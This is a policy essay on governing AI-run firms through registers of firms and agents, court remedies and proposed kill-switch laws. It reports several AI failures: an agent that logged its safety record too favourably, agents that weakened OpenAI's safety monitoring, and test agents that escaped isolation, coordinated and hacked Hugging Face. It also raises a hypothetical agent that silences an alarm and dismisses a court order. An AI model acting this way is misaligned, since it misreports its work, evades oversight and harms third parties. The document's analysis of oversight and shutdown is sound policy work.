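Competition between jurisdictions also undermines some rules more easily than others. A company can choose where to register, but the cold store still operates on the street where its customers and the nurse are. Ohio could require every ammonia plant in the state to have insurance and an independent shut-off system, even if a Marshall Islands company owned the plant. The EU's product liability rules apply to products sold in Europe, wherever the manufacturer is registered.

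Online businesses are harder to reach. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would rely on chokepoints, such as access to American customers and computing power. An invoice-checking firm from the Marshall Islands would still need a cloud provider and a payment provider to collect money from American businesses, and the law could require both to refuse unregistered agents. This would work reasonably well against a firm that wants to trade openly, but badly against one that takes only cryptocurrency and rents computers in countries that don't cooperate.

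A general ban on AI-run firms would burden law-abiding founders most, because criminals would be the quickest to move offshore or lie about who was in charge. A ban limited to companies with no human owner would burden those founders much less, because few of them want to give away a profitable business.

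## What would a register of AI-run firms record, and would it work?

A register is milder than a ban because it lets AI-run firms trade as long as the state knows they exist and who is behind them. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments have always had to make people and things visible before they could tax or regulate them. Americans already register cars, pesticides and medical devices, but Hadfield found no American register specifically for AI. The invoice-checking firm's LLC appears in its state's company records, but its entry doesn't show whether AI or human accountants check the invoices.

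### The firm, the agent and the model

A state could register the firm, the AI agent that runs it, or the model the agent runs on. These don't match one to one, since a firm can use dozens of agents and thousands of firms can depend on one model. An agent can also change models overnight, as Luna did at Andon Market.

| Subject | Who files | What the entry records | Who checks it | What people can do with it |
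|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Its owner | Owner, address for legal papers, line of business, insurance | Company registry, insurer | Victims can find someone to sue |
| Agent | Whoever deploys it | Operator, powers, signing key, current model | Inspectors, or software that tests the key | Suppliers can confirm whom they are dealing with, and regulators can withdraw permission to trade |
| Model | Its developer | Size, training data, safety tests, known risks | Specialist officials | Regulators can study a fault that many firms may share |

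The founder of the invoice firm would register both the firm and the agent, because she deployed the agent herself. At the cold store, the founder would register the firm and the automation contractor would register the agent.

In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register for the most advanced models, starting just above the size of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would disclose how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, which tests they ran and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test. The entries would be confidential because they are meant to inform officials, who mostly know only what companies choose to publish.

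### A sample entry

An entry for the cold store could combine all three subjects. The names and dates here are invented.

| Item | Entry | Who confirms it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Canal Street Cold Storage LLC | Registry | Yes |
| Owner | Dana Ruiz, identity checked March 3, 2027 | Registry | Name only |
| Emergency contact | Dana Ruiz, by phone at any hour | Registry, by test call | Officials only |
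| Business | Frozen storage at 14 Canal Street, using ammonia | Fire inspector | Yes |
| Agent | Agent 4471-A, deployed by Ortega Automation | Contractor | Yes |
| Agent's powers | Runs compressors and valves, signs contracts up to $20,000, cannot silence pressure alarms | Inspector | Safety limits only |
| Model | Developer, name and version, in use since April 2, 2027 | Developer, automatically | Yes |
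| Insurance | $50 million for injury to neighbours | Insurer | Yes |
| Logs | Copy at an outside storage company | Storage company | No |
| Incidents | Faulty pressure sensor, May 9, 2027, replaced | Fire inspector | Yes |

The morning after the leak, the nurse could look up the address in the register and find the owner, the contractor, the model's developer and an insurer. Without it, she might have to sue the LLC and wait months for a court to make it disclose the same names.

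The register would help a fire inspector even more. If two other cold stores had trouble after the same model update, the inspector could list every firm whose agent used that version to control refrigeration and warn them the same afternoon. A lawsuit would produce that list only long after somebody was hurt.

A register entry is worth little if the agent fills it in and nobody else checks it. The agent might describe its own safety limits too favorably, as Luna did when it logged the late opening at Andon Market. An inspector can check whether the agent can silence an alarm by trying it from the agent's account. Checking how an agent will behave is much harder, so a register should mainly record what the agent has the power to do.

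### Why register the agent as well?

Hadfield's case for registering agents begins with Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to test an AI by giving it $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that could do this would sign supply contracts, set prices and perhaps hire people, and an unpaid supplier would need to know whom to sue. In mid-2025 that was usually obvious, because users had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase, but it is less obvious when an agent works alone for days.

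If the law makes users or developers liable, Hadfield wants it to publicly link every agent to a human or company that can receive legal papers. Private identification schemes would not be enough, because they can bind only their members. The supplier might join one, but the nurse would have no reason to.

For a firm that already has an LLC, registering the agent adds little for victims, because the LLC is responsible anyway. It would help far more with the translation agent whose founder vanished without forming a company, although that founder is also the least likely to register. A regulator could also withdraw a faulty agent's registration and let the firm carry on with a different agent.

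Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for single instances of a system, such as one conversation with a chatbot. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier picks out a particular Boeing 747 and links to information about other 747s. An AI system's identifier could link to its safety certificates, past incidents and the person to contact if it malfunctions. If the invoice firm's agent holds 200 conversations at once and makes a false promise in one of them, an investigator could use the identifier to find the log of that conversation.

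Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where AI systems make payments or contact people, which AI-run firms do routinely. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), they add methods for tying an agent to the legal identity of a person or company, which addresses the "thin" identity problem from *How to Count AIs*.

### Registration with a reward

A car exists before anyone registers it, whereas a company comes into existence when the state accepts its papers. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, wants registration to work in the second way for AI agents, by creating a new kind of legal object with its own attributes and protections. There would be three levels:

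- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration creates the legal object and gives legal protection in return.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read.

Limited liability is the main incentive to register, though courts could still pierce the corporate veil. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price risks, which would make registration more attractive and produce more records without a government mandate.

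Limited liability may be too small a reward for registering, since a founder can already get it from an ordinary LLC. Delaware's AIC has the same problem. Werbach's scheme might appeal more to a large company that wants to separate the risks of one agent from the rest of its business, but the company can currently afford to pay for those risks. The bond is the most useful part of the scheme for victims, provided that it grows with the danger. A $100,000 bond would repay a third of the losses of the invoice firm's customers, but only 0.2% of the harm from the ammonia leak.

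### New York's register of developers

The first large American register in this field covers AI developers. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to register if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and their group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies may not develop or operate such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

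Neither the invoice firm nor the cold store would have to file, because buying access to another company's model doesn't automatically make a business a developer, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. The register also records less than the one Hadfield proposed. Developers must publish a separate report on each new model, including its intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of its catastrophic risks. But the law does not require them to disclose the model's size or training data.

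A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's companion bill. Over a year, that is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state has launched its registration portal, but a spokesperson would not explain how it would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Most will probably register anyway because they are few and well known, which would not be true of small AI-run firms.

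It is less clear who will check what the developers write. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems, but the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits under a law that also takes effect in January.

### What counts as an incident?

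The RAISE Act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the RAISE Act gives developers 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The short deadline is less useful than it looks because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Injuries count if they result from a loss of control over the model or from the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in one incident. If a model deceives its developer, that counts only if the deception evades the developer's controls outside a test and materially increases such a risk.

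OpenAI would probably not have had to report an incident like the Medicare breach under these rules, since the direct effects were minor. The incident in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring comes closer to the definition, but the company could argue that the agents had not made a catastrophe materially more likely.

The ammonia leak is hard to classify. It injured dozens of people, but the agent had permission to control the alarm it silenced, so the developer might deny that anyone had lost control of the model. Even if the leak were reportable, the cold store and its contractor would have no duty to report it. The developer would, but it might have to learn of the leak from the news.

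The nurse could report the leak herself, because the state must accept reports from the public, although it doesn't have to review them. She could not read the developer's report, which is exempt from public records law, and the act gives her no right to sue over a violation. The state's first annual summary, due in 2028, will contain only anonymised totals. A register of AI-run firms would therefore need its own rule, with a much lower threshold for reporting, that requires both the firm and whoever deployed the agent to report.

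New York City's council is considering other ways to learn about incidents. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes a package of bills that would require disclosure of certain incidents and could make city agencies report them within 24 hours. A person whose complaint led the city to recover money could receive 25% of it, or $6,250 from a $25,000 penalty. A separate bill from May would create an oversight office with an online complaints portal, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

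Council Speaker Julie Menin told Fortune that the council is not trying to stifle innovation (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). None of these bills would create a register of AI-run firms. But paying people for complaints could expose firms that avoid registering, because an angry customer or a former employee may know that an AI is in charge when the state doesn't.

### A licence plate for every agent?

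In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler responded in September with the Stop Rogue AI Act. Gottheimer compared the act to licence plates and said it would put "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

The bill would do much less than that. It tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on finding and controlling AI agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the guidance would cover how organisations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, and cut off its access at any time. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure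 AI agents*, adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards and that they would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors would face more pressure to follow them.

A police officer can look up a licence plate because the state issued it and every driver must display one. Under this bill, each organisation would keep its own list. A hospital could find an invoice-checking agent on its network, but the nurse injured by the cold store could not search the hospital's list or any other organisation's.

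The technical standards could still help a later register. They would cover tamper-proof logs, which Delaware's draft and both Argentine bills do not require, and ways of proving who built an agent without relying on the seller's word. GoDaddy and Infoblox support the bill and would probably benefit from it, since Infoblox hopes the standards will use the internet's domain name system and both companies sell services related to it. Their financial interest is not a reason to reject the idea, because domain names already let millions of computers find one another cheaply.

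Other federal proposals come closer to a public list or a duty to identify oneself. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI Agent Act, which focuses on assistants that shop or book trips for consumers, would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require web crawlers to identify themselves accurately and state their purpose, with civil penalties for violations, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026). A sponsor will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

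### What company registers have learned

The best evidence on compliance comes from registers of companies' human owners, and it is not very encouraging. The US Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, who ultimately owned or controlled them. FinCEN expected reports from about 32.6 million companies, but only about a third had filed when a Texas court suspended the law in December 2024, a month before the main deadline. Some owners were waiting to see whether the law would survive, and many had presumably never heard of it.

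In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting, which were more than 99% of those the law had covered. The original law would have worked quite well for registering AI-run firms. It exempted large operating companies only if they had more than 20 full-time US employees, so a firm without staff would have had to report, no matter how much money it made.

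Britain's company register shows how unreliable filings can be when nobody checks them. Companies House, the national registry, has published the names of companies' controlling owners since 2016. *The Companies We Keep*, a 2018 report by the campaign group Global Witness, found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. That year, the businessman Kevin Brewer became the first person convicted of filing false information. He had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was.

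On November 18, 2025, Britain began to require identity checks for directors and controlling owners, with a year to check people already on the register. Officials expected six to seven million people to need checking. The checks should remove toddlers from the register. They won't stop a founder from appointing a cousin with a valid passport, because they confirm the cousin's identity without showing whether he controls the firm.

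These two weaknesses affect how much anyone can learn from a missing entry. Suppose there are 10,000 AI-run firms and 200 of them, or 2%, are fraudulent. A bank comes across one that isn't on the register and wants to know how likely it is to be fraudulent.

| Honest firms that register | Fraudulent firms that register | Chance that an unregistered firm is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 27% |
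| 30% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 90% | 3.9% |

A firm's absence from the register is a serious warning if nearly all honest firms register and few fraudulent ones can. The bank learns almost nothing from a missing entry if registration is voluntary and most honest firms don't bother, which is a problem for Werbach's scheme and for Argentina's proposed voluntary register of algorithms. It also learns little if fraudsters can easily register under false or borrowed names. A register therefore needs wide compliance and proper identity checks before it helps anyone spot a dishonest firm, although an accurate entry can help a victim well before the register has both.

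### Old entries, business secrets and small firms

Entries about agents would go out of date much faster than entries about owners. If an agent changes models every two months and its owner has 30 days to report each change, the entry will be wrong about half the time. An annual filing would be worse. It would make more sense for the model's developer to update the version automatically, since it knows which model it is serving. The owner would then report only changes that need a human explanation, such as giving the agent control of a valve. Automatic updates wouldn't work if the firm ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

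Public entries help victims, but they can also help competitors and thieves. If suppliers knew that the cold store's agent could sign contracts up to $20,000, they might all quote $19,900. The register could keep the limit private and let a supplier ask only whether the agent has authority for a particular deal. New York will publish the names of registered developers but withhold their contact details. FinCEN's database was closed to the public but open to law enforcement and, with a customer's consent, to banks. For an AI-run firm, the nurse needs the names of the owner and the insurer, but not the agent's instructions, which a regulator or court could obtain later.

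Registering would cost the smallest firms the largest share of their revenue. FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple ownership structure would spend about $85 on its first report, which almost any business can afford. A full entry like the cold store's, with inspections and outside storage for logs, might cost $3,000 a year. That is about 3% of revenue for the invoice firm if it has 200 customers paying $40 a month, and 0.03% for a firm with annual revenue of $10 million.

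New York deals with this by registering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue and dividing the programme's costs among them. A revenue threshold would be a mistake for AI-run firms, because a firm with little money can still be dangerous if, like the cold store, it holds a lot of ammonia. The better test is how much harm the firm could do. The invoice firm could file its name, owner, agent and insurance in a few minutes, and only firms with dangerous equipment or large sums of other people's money would need an inspection.

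### Making banks and cloud providers check

A state inspector is unlikely to find an unregistered agent on a rented computer, but the agent's suppliers deal with it every day. Hadfield would therefore penalise commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, much as the law penalises employers who don't check whether a new employee may work in the country. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration too. Foreign developers and agents would also need to register before American businesses could deal with them.

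The invoice firm would give its registration number to its bank, payment company, cloud provider and model developer. Their software would check the number when the firm opened an account, and perhaps again before each transaction. Hadfield suggests that buyers of a model might need to verify its status every time they use it. A regulator could also use the register to shut the firm down, because the firm would quickly lose its suppliers if its registration were suspended.

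The first difficulty for a bank is knowing which customers are run by AI. The invoice firm's account belongs to an ordinary LLC, and the founder may have given the agent her own password. The firm's payments for computing time and design work look like any other small company's. The model's developer can see more, because the agent constantly sends it requests, but the developer may not be able to tell an agent running a business from one helping a human manager run it. A founder who approves contracts without reading them could honestly tell her bank that a person makes the decisions.

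Penalties could also make suppliers too cautious. If a bank earns $200 a year from a small customer and risks a $25,000 penalty for serving an unregistered AI-run firm, it loses money on average once the chance of a penalty exceeds 0.8% a year. The bank would have reason to turn away any young software company that seemed slightly odd. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting a bank from penalties if it asked the customer a standard question, checked the register and kept a record of the answer. A founder who lied would then be liable for the lie, which is much easier to prove than how closely she supervised her agent.

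A firm that takes only cryptocurrency and runs a downloaded model on computers abroad would escape all these checks. It would most likely sell to people who don't ask for a registration number. It would struggle to sell invoice checking to hospitals and law firms, because their accountants want a normal invoice and their rules for suppliers would require a registration number.

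## Who could order an AI-run firm to stop?

A regulator could stop some firms by suspending their entries in a register of AI agents, but no such register exists yet. Courts and agencies already have other ways to stop a business, few of which depend on whether a person or an AI agent makes its decisions. In 2026, politicians in Washington and Sacramento concentrated instead on the power to halt the models that AI-run firms depend on.

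### Powers over any business

The table shows the main powers in American law and roughly how fast they work in an urgent case.

| Power | Who can seek or use it | What they generally have to show | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Anyone with a legal claim, from a judge | Immediate harm that money can't repair | Hours to days |
| Preliminary injunction | Anyone with a legal claim, from a judge | A likely win, likely irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour an order | Weeks |
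| Asset freeze | Mostly government agencies, from a judge | A probable violation and a risk that the money will disappear | Hours to days |
| Receivership | Creditors, owners or agencies, from a judge | Fraud or serious danger to the firm's property | Days to months |
| Licence suspension | The regulator that issued the licence | Whatever its statute requires, often a danger to the public | Same day |
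| Dissolution | The state, owners and sometimes creditors, from a judge | Serious abuse of the company form, or a business that can't go on | Months |

Suppose the invoice-checking firm's faulty update is still running and the agent is telling more customers to pay bills twice. A customer could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge can grant one without hearing from the firm, for up to 14 days, and extensions usually can't bring the total past 28. After that the customer needs a preliminary injunction. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how the law halts dangerous technology, notes that the Supreme Court requires more than a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Lost money doesn't normally qualify, because damages can replace it. The customer's best argument would be that a firm with $9,000 can't pay those damages.

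The order would bind the company, its staff and anyone who knew of the order and actively helped the company disobey it. The customer should send copies to the founder, the cloud provider and the model's developer, who could act even if the agent logged the order as "no issue". The order would need careful wording. When a court ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and the judge held it in contempt. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to consider whether a company can be in contempt for breaching only the "spirit" of an injunction. If the Court decides it can't, an agent that looks for loopholes will be harder to restrain.

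The customers would have difficulty freezing the firm's $9,000. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's money just to protect someone who is suing for damages, although state laws sometimes allow it. Agencies can get a freeze more easily. The CFTC, which sued Ooki DAO, can ask a court to freeze assets before the defendant has heard of the case. A freeze would probably stop an AI-run firm quickly, because the agent needs money to pay for computing time.

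Receivership suits AI-run firms best. The court appoints a person to take over the company's property, in effect giving the firm the accountable human it lacked. That person can collect the passwords, replace the agent and keep the useful parts of the business going. But judges treat receivership as an extraordinary remedy, and the receiver has to be paid. At $400 an hour, the invoice firm's $9,000 would cover less than 23 hours of work.

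Regulators act faster where a business needs a licence. California suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. No comparable agency oversees invoice checking, but the cold store might be subject to a similar power because it uses ammonia. As Perez explains, the Clean Air Act lets the federal environmental regulator ask a court to immediately halt dangerous pollution. If there is no time to sue, the regulator can issue its own order for up to 60 days.

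A regulator can sometimes restrict how a business uses AI without closing it. A 2024 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. A similar order could require the invoice firm's founder to put a person in charge.

Dissolution is the slowest remedy, and the software can outlast the company, as with an AIC. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, offer a better precedent for a case like the translation agent, whose founder vanished. Courts have issued emergency orders against botnets' unnamed operators so that investigators could cut off the machines and web addresses the networks relied on, though someone has to find those machines first.

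### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has gathered the best evidence on what happens in practice. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify every case under rules he had fixed in advance, and he used a set procedure to resolve their disagreements. He then dropped 187 cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

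In 972 of the remaining 1,213 cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, software patch or lawsuit didn't count as a stop. Of the other 241 systems, companies withdrew 76 themselves, agencies or governments halted 58, courts halted 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, which is closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, stopped 32.

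Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972. He counted a stop as available if somebody could have triggered it, either with a switch or with a legal power. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible only in principle. Perez classed 506 of these (80%) as legal gaps, where the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make somebody else use them. He classed the remaining 126 as technical gaps, where somebody would first have had to build the means.

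This supports writing new stop powers, but less strongly than the 80% figure suggests. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases, and Perez has no agreement figure for whether a gap was legal or technical. His rules also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although he accepts that platforms can't reliably screen it out in advance.

More importantly for AI-run firms, the result reverses for systems that acted on their own over several steps. The gap was technical in 30 of those 35 cases. However, most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. A car that can't recognise a lorry needs better sensors, but an invoice agent works through accounts that somebody can close. Perez observes that a model's output has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, and that people can stop that software by ordinary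 means, such as revoking a password. Legal authority may therefore matter more for AI-run firms than for self-driving cars, but six cases are far too few to be sure.

### Two shutdowns in the summer of 2026

The debate in Congress followed two emergencies, neither of which was ended with a law written for AI. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1, so a firm whose agent relied on it had to find another model or wait almost three weeks.

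The government had used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models but wanted them to follow a fair process set out in statute.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up a message board. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the software scoring them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI needed another four days to trace it to its own agents, as Perez recounts. Until then, even a government with full power to order a shutdown would not have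 known whom to order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the government such a power. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down a process that it believes is contributing to ongoing harm.

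The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar connection.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

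The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to revise these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

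The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds don't require injury, and include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator didn't intend. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check.

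Penalties would reach $2 million a day for violating the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest company covered could owe as much as a year's revenue from the technology after defying an order for 25 days.

The kill-switch bill's emergency power might not have covered either of the summer's emergencies, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses both. The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from covered incidents, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Lieu could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet, but the bill should state this explicitly. In Anthropic's case, researchers had shown how to get around a safeguard, which is a covered incident only if the model then does something the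 bill lists.

The power would be a much better fit for the cases OpenAI disclosed in October. Agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring probably caused a covered incident, if they did so outside a test.

### Who decides, on what evidence?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) warn that the kill-switch proposals leave basic matters dangerously unclear, including who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein had made a related complaint about the order to Anthropic. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argued that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it.

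Lieu responds that his bill provides "clear authority and process". It is clear at least about who decides. The Homeland Security secretary would decide after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, whereas the legal basis for the June order was never published.

The bill is vaguer about evidence. It requires the secretary to determine that an incident occurred, but it sets no standard of proof and doesn't require advice from an independent expert. Past stops show why this matters. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a federal judge blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Yet the aviation regulator grounded every 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, and rightly, because the planes shared a flawed design. Copies of an AI model share flaws too, but firms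 use them for different work. The same fault could be harmless in an agent that writes newsletters and deadly in one that controls ammonia valves.

The appeal process favours speed. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This is better than Delaware's draft, which allows no appeal to a court, but only the company that received the order could challenge it. Firms that use the model might get a notice but couldn't appeal.

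Other critics doubt that the government would use the power well. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks officials are very unlikely to act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and do no more. The Hugging Face breach supports his first point, since the victim had stopped the attack before anyone knew its source. But an attack that lasted for weeks would give officials more time. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, responds to the complaint about innovation by comparing kill switches to brakes, which let cars go fast.

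Reason also reports the concern that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors had evidently already been working on it.

### A switch that only the company controls

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a lighter rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul suggested a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused.

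Kennedy's approach avoids giving officials a power they might abuse. It would work when a company wants to stop its model, as companies did in 76 of Perez's cases. It wouldn't help if the company disagreed about the danger or feared losing customers to a rival.

The Frontier Act, another House bill, would instead let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senators had also been negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by late September. All these bills face the same January 3 deadline as the Stop Rogue AI Act.

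### California's recommendations

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". He returned to the idea on September 18, 2026, with Executive Order N-9-26, in which he asked officials and outside experts for recommendations by November 16. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

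California Governor Gavin Newsom published the proposals on November 18. In an emergency, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. This requirement is stronger than the one in Delaware's draft, which accepts the owner's sworn statement. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days.

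Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that independent testers would check models both during training and after release. Gillian Hadfield, who has argued for registering AI agents, was one of the four experts on the panel.

None of this is law yet. Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign the bills they pass after he takes office. Meanwhile, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying to use existing law to hold OpenAI responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. He sued the company in the week Newsom released the recommendations.

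### Europe's stop button

The European Union has passed a rule that covers some AI-run firms. Article 14 of its AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A firm using such a system must appoint the overseer and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. A firm with no people therefore couldn't lawfully use a high-risk system.

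These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery.

The duties will also miss many firms, because the high-risk list leaves out tasks such as checking invoices. It does include recruiting staff and judging whether people can repay loans, so in Europe an agent that hired workers as Luna did would need an overseer.

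Perez points out that the Act gives no public authority the power to press the stop button. National regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling it for the firms that use it. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can order a withdrawal. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These provisions don't specify who should stop an agent in the middle of a task or when it may start again.

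### The firms that these powers miss

The American proposals would regulate the companies that make or sell the largest models. Like New York's register of developers, they would not cover the invoice firm or the cold store. The ammonia leak would not clearly trigger the Kill Switch Act either, because it killed nobody and caused $50 million of harm, half the bill's threshold. The agent was also pursuing its owner's goal of keeping the food cold.

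If the secretary did find a covered incident, halting the model would stop the cold store's agent, but it would also cut off every other firm that used the model. Suspending the cold store's account would be far more sensible, and the bill would require developers to be able to do that. Suspension would work only if the developer could identify the cold store's account and the agent could not switch to another model. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares a model to an actor with understudies, because the software around it can call another company's model.

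That other model might be open-weight, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A firm that runs its own copy has no account for the developer to suspend and no supplier that the secretary could order to cut it off. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the congressman argues that advanced closed-weight models, which their developers keep under their own control, are already hacking companies. This is a good reason to start with those models, but doing so gives a dishonest firm a reason to choose an open-weight one.

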